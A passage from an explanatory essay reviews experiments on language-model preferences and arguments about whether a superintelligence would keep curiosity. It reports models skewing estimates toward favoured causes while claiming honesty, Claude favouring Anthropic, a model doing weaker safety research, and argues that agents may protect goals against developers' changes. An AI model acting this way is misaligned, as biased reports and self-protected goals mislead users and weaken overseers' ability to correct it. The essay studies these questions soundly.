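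In one experiment, models chose between doing a task and doing twice as much of it. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. When the two kinds of task needed equally long answers, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between the difference and a standard index of capability was 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Among the nine that did not reason first, it was 0.58, which could be chance with so few models.

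Wang and colleagues conclude that the models are averse to tedium, but the models may instead be avoiding mistakes. Sorting 160 words gives twice as many chances of a definite error as sorting 80, whereas nobody can mark a metaphor wrong in the same way. Models trained on problems with checkable answers might have learned to keep such answers short. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by using tasks that are tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same word repeatedly.

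In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but 20 were artificial ones that the researchers call "leisure" questions. To produce them, the researchers took pieces that models had written freely and had a language model invent a casual question that each piece might answer, such as what is so special about fungi. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine categories of Quora questions.

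They measured the preferences on the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings. If one option scores *d* points more than another, the model should choose it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically more than 600 points, so the model would choose the favourite about 97 per cent of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. In a similar test with professional tasks, they preferred scientific and technical work to real estate.

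The way the team made the leisure questions partly accounts for the models' preference for them. A model that tends to write reflective prose when it can write anything will probably also favour questions that allow such prose, so the two experiments may measure the same habit. The artificial questions might also have appealed to models because a model wrote them, although the researchers took care to make them sound like real ones.

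Some of the choices depended largely on the order of the options. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever option came first by odds of 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues corrected their preference scores for this effect, but not their measure of consistency, which counts cycles like the tea drinker's. More capable models had fewer cycles. When the team left out the models most swayed by order, this trend weakened for the Quora questions, and no clear trend remained for the professional tasks.

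Neither experiment made the models accept a penalty to get what they preferred. A model that picks the shorter list saves effort, and one that picks a question about fungi gives up only the chance to answer a different question. The prompt for the Quora questions also included an instruction to pick the question the model would prefer to answer.

### Paying for a favourite subject

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested whether language models would give something up to act on a preference. They repeatedly asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 most often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while the older Sonnet 3.7 had less consistent preferences. The researchers then built a virtual hallway with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room were about the model's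 favourite subjects, those in another contained coding problems, those in a third contained repetitive tasks, and those in the fourth criticised the model.

In some sessions the model could move freely between rooms. In others, after it had read four letters, it received 200 coins and learned that entering the favourite room now cost 20 coins and entering the critical room cost 2. In a third version the model instead earned coins for entering rooms, with ten times as many for the critical room as for the favourite. Each model had ten sessions of each kind.

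| Average letters read, favourite room / critical room | Free entry | Favourite costs ten times more | Critical room pays ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 2.7 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

Opus 4 still read most in its favourite room when entry cost ten times as much. Tagliabue and Dung argue that such a large price difference could be expected to reduce demand almost to zero, so the remaining visits suggest a strong preference.

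But the coins may not have been worth anything to the model. They bought nothing except entry to the rooms, and the researchers acknowledge that they gave the model no reason to save them. In the eight sessions with a recorded final balance, Opus 4 finished with an average of 154 of its 200 coins, so it could have afforded several more visits. One payment also let it read every letter in a room. Since it usually began in its favourite room, it probably read some of that room's six letters before the charges started.

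The evidence would be more convincing if the agent gave up something it needed for its task. Suppose an agent has 20 turns to repair a program and can fix one fault per turn. If it knowingly used three turns to read letters about consciousness, it would give up 15 per cent of the repairs it could have made, about as much as the keenest monkey gave up to find out early about its juice.

The coins were just as useless when the rooms gave them out, yet they drew both Sonnet models to the critical room. Sonnet 3.7 spent much of its time walking in and out to get more, and collected about 1,150 coins in ten minutes. A rough test of a final motive is whether an agent would want the thing without any further benefit. By that test, collecting coins is a better candidate than reading about consciousness. But collecting coins may equally be a habit, since much of a model's training rewards it for raising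 a score.

Opus 4 sometimes collected coins in the same way, but in one session it stopped visiting rooms, wrote "I need to resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins", and read no more letters. It may have acted on a motive that overrode the incentive, or it may have done what a thoughtful character would do in a story about temptation.

### A liking without a visible reason

It is hard to tell whether a model acts on a preference or just continues the text, because the text usually contains clues to what the model should prefer. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, removed the clues. They recorded the internal activity of seven models as they processed passages about good states, such as contentment and serenity, and bad states, such as distress and dread. Subtracting the average activity for the bad states from the average for the good ones gave a pattern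 that they could add to a model's activity or subtract from it, a technique called steering.

Each model "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. It visited each place six times and wrote a few sentences about each visit. In the most careful version, the model wrote all the text without steering. The researchers then fed the text back through the model, steering it only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking the model which zone it would continue in. The words were the same in every condition, and only the model's stored record of processing them differed.

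Five of the seven models tended to choose the zone with positive steering and avoid the one with negative steering, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Adding random patterns of the same strength had much less effect.

In another experiment, one of these models, OLMo-2-32B, could cancel the steering or apply it to itself. It cancelled strong negative steering on about 35 per cent of turns and positive steering on 4 or 5 per cent. But it did not clearly seek out positive steering, which it applied in 13.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 10 per cent when it had not been steered.

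These models were therefore acting on something other than the words in the conversation. But the experimenters had planted the preference, so the study shows that a model can act on a hidden preference, not that it normally has one. The preference may not have been the model's own, either. When the text said that Maya had visited the zones, steering during her visits affected the model's choice about as much as steering during its own visits. It also affected what the model expected of Sam, who had never been to either zone. The steering seems to have made the model treat the zone as good or bad for anyone.

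### When the work affects something the model favours

If a preference works like a human incentive, a model should try harder when success would bring about an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). Each model first chose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. A ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted about 94 per cent of the others correctly.

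The researchers then asked the models to write four kinds of competition entry: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models judged the entries in pairs without being told what was at stake.

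| Difference between the two prompts | Share of contests the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome rather than low-ranked | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard rather than none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome rather than none | 40.5% |

A result of 50 per cent would mean no difference, and the result for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from 50 per cent. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, the models did no better work than with nothing at stake. The other rows show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference.

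The models may not have believed the sponsor was real. In *Do LLMs have desires*, a forum discussion of the study, a reader said it was hard to put human lives at stake in an essay competition and keep it realistic. The reply was that more obvious stakes could show the models what the experimenters wanted. Disbelief alone does not easily explain why the models did worse work when the outcome was harmful, but their training may have taught them to hold back whenever a prompt mentions certain kinds of harm, whether or not they believe it.

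Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had already found a similar split in five models. Without being told to act on their preferences, the models tended to recommend donations to the organisations they preferred, and refused more often when asked to recommend the others. But their preferences had mixed effects on the quality of their work on simple questions and no effect on complex tasks.

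Preferences can also affect answers that are supposed to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate, as accurately as they could, quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate exceeded some threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A matching prompt swapped the two causes. An unbiased model would give the same estimates on average in both cases, but most models' estimates leaned in the direction that would send the money to the good cause.

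In one example, an estimate below 40 million spots would help the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it lowering its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million, while repeatedly saying that it was being honest. Qwen3.6 openly planned to land on the good side of its threshold. It also reasoned that the user wanted the good cause to get the money, so some of this bias may be a misguided attempt to help.

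That explanation fits another of the team's tests less well. A user who could not decide between two leisure activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had separately said they preferred, even when they could use a clock to randomize the choice. Claude models also judged a collapse in AI investment less likely when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering its competitor OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias. Many of these biases are small, but they make the answers less accurate or less random than the user asked for.

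So preferences affected the answers in Betley and colleagues' tests but did not improve the work in Zhou and Ackerman's. This may be because helping the good cause only required a different number, whereas winning the competition required a better essay. A slight preference may be enough to change a choice but not to increase effort. However, an exploratory experiment by Betley's team counts against this explanation, because models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The teams also used different models, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced ones. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

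### Spiritual bliss and agent religions

The behaviour that most resembles ritual appeared when Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, telling them little more than that they had complete freedom. According to the system card, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model's testing, the copies soon began discussing consciousness in 90 to 100 per cent of conversations. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and expressions of gratitude, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or almost empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to do it.

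In such conversations the copies could do as they liked. But the same pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated tests that gave the model a task or role. Those cases are better evidence of a preference the task did not call for.

Tagliabue and Dung saw something similar in Sonnet 4, which would stop reading letters and write one diary entry after another about having reached "a curious state of completion". They suspect the loop began because the model had lost track of how many letters were left. Sonnet 3.7 also got stuck, but it only waited. Anthropic has kept checking its models for unprompted prayers and mantras, and has generally found less of this behaviour in later models than in Opus 4.

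The writer Scott Alexander suggested that these conversations come from a slight lean in Claude towards spiritual talk, which grows as each copy responds to the other. If every reply were 10 per cent more spiritual than the one before, the conversation would be about 17 times as spiritual after 30 replies. A lean too small to notice in a single answer could therefore dominate a long exchange, even if Claude had no strong desire for bliss. If he is right, other models might drift in other directions, and an occasional message from a person might be enough to stop the drift.

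A more elaborate case came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents were posting about a religion called Crustafarianism, which had scriptures, prophets and tenets such as "memory is sacred". One owner said that his agent had set it up while he slept. The tenet about memory is partly practical, since these agents lose whatever they have not written down.

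People strongly influenced what happened there. They wrote the files that described their agents' personalities and could tell an agent what to post. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent.

Ning Li then used the timing of posts to estimate how often people had intervened. Agents on Moltbook normally ran at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person was prompting them. Li examined six phenomena that had attracted wide attention and could trace none of them to a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with irregular timing, one showed a mixed pattern, and two had too few posts to judge. The method can't show what people told their agents to write, so some agents may have invented doctrines after a vague suggestion. Even so, Moltbook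 is poor evidence that agents form religions by themselves.

Believers also gave up little. An agent that recited a tenet used a small part of its owner's computing budget, a far smaller sacrifice than hanging a cart from hooks in one's skin, so nobody could have used the recital to tell committed agents from uncommitted ones.

### Where these preferences may come from

Human writing is the most obvious source. A language model first learns to predict text in which people complain about dull work, wonder what consciousness is and describe mystical experiences. The text also includes much fiction about artificial minds left alone to reflect on themselves. A model trained to continue such writing may produce more of it when nothing else is required.

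Developers then train the model to be a particular kind of assistant. In 2024 Anthropic described training Claude for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model wrote several answers to a message, ranked them by how well they fitted the desired character, and learned from the ranking. This training could explain why Claude models return so readily to philosophical subjects while GPT-5 and o3 gave themselves projects. It explains the silence and Sanskrit less well, unless a curious and warm character tends to end up there when it talks to itself.

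Berg and Kaiser could see when one preference appeared because the developers of OLMo-2-32B had published copies of the model from several stages of training. The earliest copy, which had only learned to predict text, already represented good and bad states much as the finished model did, but steering barely affected which zone it chose. The effect appeared mainly at a later stage, when the model learned from pairs of answers, one better than the other. Apparently, the model learned the difference between good and bad from human text, and the later training connected that difference to its choices. The developers were trying to improve the model's answers and probably did not intend to give it likes and dislikes.

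Nobody has traced the aversion to tedium in the same way. Wang and colleagues call it emergent because a company that sells models for tedious work is unlikely to train them to avoid it. But they had no copies of the models from before the later training, so they can't say whether the aversion came from human text or from something the developers did accidentally. Some models were also trained on text that other models wrote, and may have picked up preferences from it.

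In 2024 Joel Leibo and his colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed an account of how such influences lead to action. They argue that people often follow something like March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness, asking what someone like them would do, and that language models can do the same. On this view, a model can act by completing the pattern that its role and circumstances suggest, without having to want an outcome and work out how to get it.

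Zhou and Ackerman's results fit this account rather well. Telling a model that it was a world-class essayist changed who it was supposed to be and improved its essays, while offering it an outcome it favoured changed only what it stood to gain and left its essays the same.

Another of Tagliabue and Dung's experiments suggests that a small change to the prompt can alter how a model presents itself. They gave Claude Opus 4 a questionnaire about purpose, autonomy and other aspects of wellbeing, scored from 42 to 294. Its average score rose from 178 to 204 when the instructions also asked it to put its answers in a block of computer code. Its answers were consistent within each version. This shift might occur if the model infers from the prompt what sort of character is speaking, but should not occur if it has a single settled view of itself.

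Pattern completion explains the hidden steering less easily, because the text gave the models no indication of which zone someone like them would prefer. It may therefore explain much of what models do, but not all of it.

### Does an imitated motive count?

Szeider thinks that training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what the models did when left free to choose, and describes their behavior as pattern-matching rather than self-awareness. Motives learned by imitation can still be real, since people acquire many of their own that way. A girl may begin to fast because her parents do, and years later keep the fast alone because she wants to, despite her hunger and even though nobody would know if she ate. Like a taste for sugar, an imitated motive can be final, meaning that the person wants the thing for its own sake.

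However, a model that imitates a preference may not act on it in other settings. An actor who plays a miser will still lend a colleague money offstage. Likewise, a model may write movingly about resisting coins only because the scene calls for it.

One way to test this is to change an agent's role and keep everything else the same. Suppose a company gives an agent a research budget, and the agent spends 5 per cent of it on telescope time that none of its projects needs. The company then tells a copy of the agent that it is an accountant, with the same budget and projects. If the copy stops buying telescope time, the motive came from the role. If copies in many different roles keep buying it, even when money runs short, the spending is still predictable, even though they learned it from human astronomers.

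A motive that belongs to a role can still have large effects. The actor goes home after the play, but a company may run the same model in the same role all day, in thousands of copies. If each of them spends 5 per cent of its budget on telescope time, the company loses 5 per cent of the total, whether the agents are curious or only doing what a curious agent would do. The company could probably stop the spending by rewriting the role, which it could not do so easily if the motive had become part of the model. (Whether a much more capable agent would keep such a motive is a separate question.)

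## Would a superintelligence replace curiosity with calculation?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a superintelligence would probably do without human curiosity, because it could calculate which facts were worth finding out. A company can stop an agent from buying useless telescope time by rewriting its role. A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own motives, and giving up the telescope time would leave it more resources for its other goals.

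### Any goal with any intelligence

Their argument assumes what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A highly intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

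A mind could recognize that knowledge is worth having for its own sake and still not want it, if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if a fully rational agent would have to want certain things, an agent could be superb at planning without being rational in that sense. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about future pain in the usual way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan expertly around his preferences, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

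The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. It allows for a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi, but also for one that loves marine biology or keeps a weekly fast. It therefore can't show by itself that a superintelligence will lack curiosity or ritual.

Bostrom suggests other ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. Its designers may have managed to give it a particular goal, or it may have inherited the motives of a human brain that they copied. Some means, which he calls convergent, are so widely useful that agents with almost any goal would adopt them, just as most people want money whatever they plan to do with it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that investigation is convergent but curiosity is not, so an agent will be curious only if something in its design or training makes it so.

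### The argument

Soares argues in a 2023 essay, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, that an artificial agent won't necessarily value curiosity as people do. People use the word "curiosity" for something they value for its own sake, for a drive that evolution gave them, and for the behaviour that helps them figure out the world. An artificial agent will need the behaviour to achieve anything difficult. Soares compares this with survival, which a robot may want only because it can't fetch the coffee if a truck has run it over. Similarly, Bostrom remarks that nobody would say people have a "drive" to fill in their tax returns, although most people do it.

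Yudkowsky and Soares gave a fuller version in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Investigating the unknown is useful for almost any goal.
2. A feeling of curiosity is only one of many ways to make a mind investigate.
3. Calculating the value of information is another way, and a superintelligence could do the work more efficiently like that.
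4. An agent with limited resources has a reason to do useful work efficiently, whatever it wants.
5. So a superintelligence that did not feel curious would not give itself the feeling.
6. A superintelligence that did feel curious might well replace the feeling with calculation.

Calculating whether to investigate something is hardest when nobody can foresee what the information will be good for. Suppose a curious person digs up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculation could also lead a mind to dig. In their view, people are curious about odd patches because looking into such things often helped their ancestors, and a mind could learn the same lesson explicitly.

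In a hypothetical example, checking a patch uses 1 unit of resources, and one patch in 50 hides something worth 100 units. Checking returns 2 units on average, so the agent should check every patch, even though it can't predict what it will find under any of them. If only one patch in 200 hid anything, checking would return 0.5 units on average, so the agent should skip them.

They also think human curiosity does its job rather badly. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor threw lightning bolts, and many students today are bored by the mathematics that explains lightning, although it is far more useful. Evolution has not had time to adjust people's sense of wonder to modern science. Curiosity also distracts people with puzzle games that teach them nothing they need.

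To show why an agent wouldn't give itself the feeling of curiosity, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pill that makes people delight in opening car doors. Drivers already open car doors because they have to, but few would want the pill. Someone who took it might keep opening and closing the door instead of buying groceries.

An agent that wants only to fill the universe with small titanium cubes would refuse to become curious, even if it were told how pleasant curiosity is. It can predict that a curious version of itself would be happy and would never want to change back, but also that this version would make fewer cubes. A person offered a pill that would make them care only about titanium cubes would refuse for the same reason, however contented they would be afterwards.

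### Boredom and honour

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to boredom and the love of novelty. A mind that never got bored could still avoid doing the same things over and over by calculating when to try something new.

Suppose an agent has a lever that always gives a reward of 6. A second lever either always gives 10, with a probability of 0.3, or always gives 2. Trying the second lever once gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 on average, which is 1.6 less than the first lever gives. But if the second lever turns out to be better, the agent gains an extra 4 on every later pull, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 per later pull. The agent should therefore try the second lever if it has at least three pulls left. After that it knows which lever is better and should pull only that one, even if it has a million pulls left, whereas a bored person might go back to the worse lever for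 a change.

Their example is an agent that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, never repeating one, and then eat the best cheesecake over and over until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this dull, but it would not care.

They say they could make much the same argument about honour, duty to one's parents and friendship. But it is less convincing for these motives than for curiosity. A fact is equally useful whether curiosity or calculation led the agent to it, whereas people trust a friend partly because of the friend's motives. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, by Miller and colleagues (2020), points out that an agent can do worse if others treat it worse because they know it is rational.

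An agent can even calculate that it would benefit from adding a final motive. In Bostrom's example, an agent that nobody trusts gains by coming to value keeping its word for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a binding contract might work just as well, or that a superintelligence with no rivals would not need anyone's trust.

### Machines that share what they learn

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, first published as a comment on Soares's essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that some machines may not even need to behave curiously. His main example is play. A kitten spends months stumbling as it learns to pounce, because nobody can copy a trained cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with a copy of an expert's brain and would need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its new body.

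He also thinks curiosity benefits an animal only when the world is unpredictable enough to be worth exploring but regular enough to learn from, and when the animal can remember what it finds and will live long enough to use it. Machines that pool their experience can divide the exploring among themselves. They can also learn from people's mistakes, including those in the many videos of dangerous stunts.

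The best method for a group of machines may sometimes look like the opposite of curiosity. Suppose a mining company's robots estimate a 50 per cent chance that the ore is in the north, 30 per cent that it is in the east and 20 per cent that it is in the west. The company could send robots in each direction in those proportions and have each dig as if it were certain of finding the ore. Each robot would ignore the other two directions, but the group would soon find the ore.

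Pooling also makes exploration more valuable in total. If a discovery costs $100 to make and is worth $1 to each machine, a machine working alone should not look for it, but a fleet of 10,000 machines gains $10,000 from it. Each machine then has less need to explore, but the fleet has more reason to ensure that some do, since a machine or person must acquire knowledge before others can copy it. Branwen's argument therefore counts more against the idea that every machine needs curiosity than against the idea of a fleet that devotes substantial resources to exploration.

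### Adding a motive and giving one up

The reasoning that stops an agent from adding curiosity to its goals also gives a curious agent a reason to keep it. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to preserve them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources. It spends 10 on research that lets it make two titanium cubes from each remaining unit. If it also has a taste for discovery, it spends another 10 on research that will never help with cubes. It makes 20 fewer cubes as a result, but it values the discoveries as much as 30 cubes.

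| | Cubes made | Value to an agent that wants only cubes | Value to an agent that also wants discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the taste for discovery | 160 | 160 | 190 |
| Without it | 180 | 180 | 180 |

The agent that wants only cubes would lose 20 by adding the taste, and the agent that already has it would lose 10 by giving it up, so both calculate correctly when they stay as they are. The claim that a superintelligence would not add curiosity is therefore much better supported than the claim that it would remove curiosity it already had.

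In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares expect agents to make their search for information more efficient "if they don't otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way". They also distinguish a drive from the part of a mind that approves of it. A smoker who craves a cigarette may gladly take a pill that stops the craving, and an agent might likewise feel drawn to novelty without valuing it. Goal-content integrity, the tendency of an agent to preserve its goals, would protect only what the agent values. So whether a curious agent would change depends on whether it regards its curiosity as a goal or a nuisance.

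Agents may also lack the foresight that goal-content integrity requires. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compared three designs for an agent that can rewrite itself.

| How the agent judges a plan | What it does to its goals |
|---|---|
| By whatever goals it will have at the time | Rewrites them so that every outcome gets full marks |
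| By its present goals, but ignoring how a rewrite would change its later actions | Is indifferent, and may change them by accident |
| By its present goals, allowing for how a rewrite would change its later actions | Makes only changes that do no harm to those goals |

A curious top-row agent would give up its curiosity, but it would give up a goal of making titanium cubes just as readily. Only a bottom-row agent would refuse to become curious, as Yudkowsky and Soares's cube maker does, and such an agent would keep any curiosity that was already among its goals.

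In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to its ends, because it no longer has that end. If they are right, a curious agent could drop its curiosity, or an incurious one take it up, without being irrational, which weakens both predictions. However, Everitt and colleagues' result still applies to any agent that in fact chooses each rewrite by how well it would serve its present goals.

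Even a far-sighted agent may sometimes give up a goal. Bostrom notes that storing or processing part of a goal might take more resources than it is worth if the agent will hardly ever need it. Other agents can also pressure it to change its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines an agent that wants paperclips and a more intelligent agent that can read its goals and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The first agent works out that obeying will get it more paperclips, so it rewrites itself. The owners of a curious agent might put it in a similar position by threatening to replace it with a cheaper one.

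An agent also won't necessarily do something just because it would help with one of its goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, arguing that an agent may have a rich set of final goals and that staying alive should be judged by whether it serves the whole set. The same is true of efficiency. Removing curiosity would bring the agent in the example 20 more cubes, but it also wants discoveries, and by its own measure it would be worse off.

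### When the calculation goes wrong

An agent may misjudge the value of information because it relies on its own estimates. Suppose a robot is 99 per cent sure that a closed door leads to a furnace, which would mean a loss of 1,000, and sees a 1 per cent chance that it leads to supplies worth 5,000. It expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 940 by opening the door, so it never does, even if the supplies are there. A robot that sometimes opened doors regardless of this calculation would find them.

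Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent that always takes the action it estimates to be best may explore too little and get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. Designers can make it sometimes act at random, but the agent will usually expect to do worse that way, so it may rewrite itself to stop. A self-modifying agent might therefore remove its curiosity when curiosity would have corrected its mistake. This makes it more plausible that some agents would give up exploring, but it also shows that calculation is not always more effective than curiosity.

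A superintelligence could reduce its overconfidence by keeping track of how often its confident beliefs had proved wrong. It might also take a quick look before deciding whether to investigate further. But it would still have limited time to think. An agent that can run any combination of 30 experiments has more than a billion combinations to compare, so it will need rules of thumb. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest some, such as always investigating a mysterious squawking noise but checking discoloured ground only when that takes little effort.

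An agent can follow a rule of thumb without valuing the action for its own sake. A doctor may order a blood test for every patient with a certain symptom, for example, without working out the benefit each time or valuing blood tests in themselves. In people, though, seeking information seems to have become both a useful habit and a final motive. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (2016) suggests that seeking information matters so much for learning and long-term reward that it may have acquired a value of its own, "through evolution or development", and that boredom may have become unpleasant in a similar way. If this can happen during development, training might also lead a machine to value information for its own sake.

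### How does an agent become that clever?

A reader of Soares's essay accepted that a superintelligence could use planning to find useful things to investigate, but asked "how do you get there?" The reader expected powerful minds to have curiosity drives by default, because these drives help a learner improve while it is still too weak to calculate what it needs to know.

Success may be too rare for an agent to learn from. An agent that earns a reward only after 20 correct moves in a row, with four options each time, will find the reward by chance about once in a trillion attempts. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rewarding the agent for learning about the world or mastering new skills can help in such cases, as a curiosity bonus helped agents in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

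An agent can learn to explore without a bonus for exploring, as Rentschler and Roberts (2025) found in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They trained a language model to choose between three levers that paid out with different, unknown probabilities, which changed after 30 pulls on average. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and always choosing the best lever scores 1, the model scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for a standard method that explores deliberately. When the probabilities changed after every pull, so that nothing the model learned was useful later, its score was indistinguishable from chance. It also did no better than chance with a very short memory.

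These results fit the claim that investigation can be purely a means, but they don't show that the model calculated the value of information. It explored about equally well when the researchers trained it to maximize only the reward from the current pull, which gave it no incentive to gather information for later ones. It seems to have acted fairly randomly when it had little information and more predictably as it learned. This is closer to another of Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestions, that machines may investigate in a way that resembles neither human curiosity nor explicit calculation. In a harder game, however, in which the model had to cross a grid without falling into holes, training it to count rewards from later rounds raised its score from 0.41 to 0.67.

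The experiment answers only part of the question. Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on records of random play, so it did not have to find the first rewards itself. Random play works well with three levers, but it would almost never find a reward that took 20 correct moves. Developers might instead use records of people or other machines succeeding at many tasks. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) describes a method of this kind, which teaches an agent ways of exploring that it can reuse in new situations. Despite the title, the aim is to gather only the information a task requires.

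Developers who use a curiosity bonus have a reason to phase it out. A lasting bonus can keep an agent exploring what it already understands and steer it away from the best solution, according to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Dai and colleagues' bonus for language models helped only when they reduced it during training. So a strong learner might need a curiosity reward only early on.

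Developers might give a weak agent a bonus for novelty, and the agent might come to value novelty for its own sake. If the developers have not removed this motive by the time the agent can understand and rewrite its own goals, goal-content integrity gives the agent a reason to protect it. The more an agent needs curiosity to become superintelligent, the more likely this outcome is.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for something similar. They say language models may "get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values just like humans did". Terminal values are what other writers call final goals. They add that an agent rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth knowing, but they think these instincts would very probably differ from human curiosity.

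Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the company Mechanize, think training is more predictable than this. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they reply to the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution shapes a brain only indirectly, through genes that contain very little of what the brain goes on to learn. Training adjusts all of a network's connections directly, so they compare it to upbringing instead. A child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They also argue that when language models misbehave, they do so in recognisably human ways.

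If Barnett and colleagues are right, developers who try to make a model curious will probably succeed, and so will those who try to make it incurious. Whether a superintelligence is curious would then depend mostly on what its developers wanted. In passages that the essay quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to imitate people and please its users will sound friendly whatever is going on inside it. That is a good reason to be cautious about treating a model's words as evidence of its motives, whether human or alien. The experiments on current models, which didn't rely only on what the models said they liked, gave mixed results.

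### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone who accepts the argument might conclude that a superintelligence would lack human-style curiosity, that it would have no interest in knowledge for its own sake, or that it would have no final motives for costly action at all. The argument supports these conclusions to very different degrees.

There is a good case that a superintelligence would replace human-style curiosity with calculation. Human curiosity is complicated: people enjoy finding things out, approve of that enjoyment, and may even feel kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a container in the rubbish. A mind could lack all of this and still investigate whatever it needed to. An agent that did not learn from people would be very unlikely to end up with the same combination. It would be less surprising in an agent descended from a language model, because language models learn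 from an enormous amount of writing by curious people.

The case against any final interest in knowledge is weaker. It works for an agent that starts without such an interest, but an agent that has one can calculate too. Everitt and colleagues' framework even includes agents that want nothing but knowledge. In their version, the utility of a history *h*, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far, is

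*u*(*h*) = 1 − *ρ*(*h*),

where *ρ*(*h*) is the probability the agent gave to that history. A history to which it gave a probability of 0.9 is worth 0.1, and one to which it gave 0.2 is worth 0.8. (An agent with exactly this goal might settle in front of a noisy television.) It would need no feelings to pursue the goal, and could plan each experiment as coldly as an accountant. Their result about self-rewriting would apply to it as well, so if it judged every change by its present goal, it would go on wanting knowledge. Replacing a feeling with calculation changes how an agent searches, but not necessarily why. (Whether such an agent would keep people around to study comes up later.)

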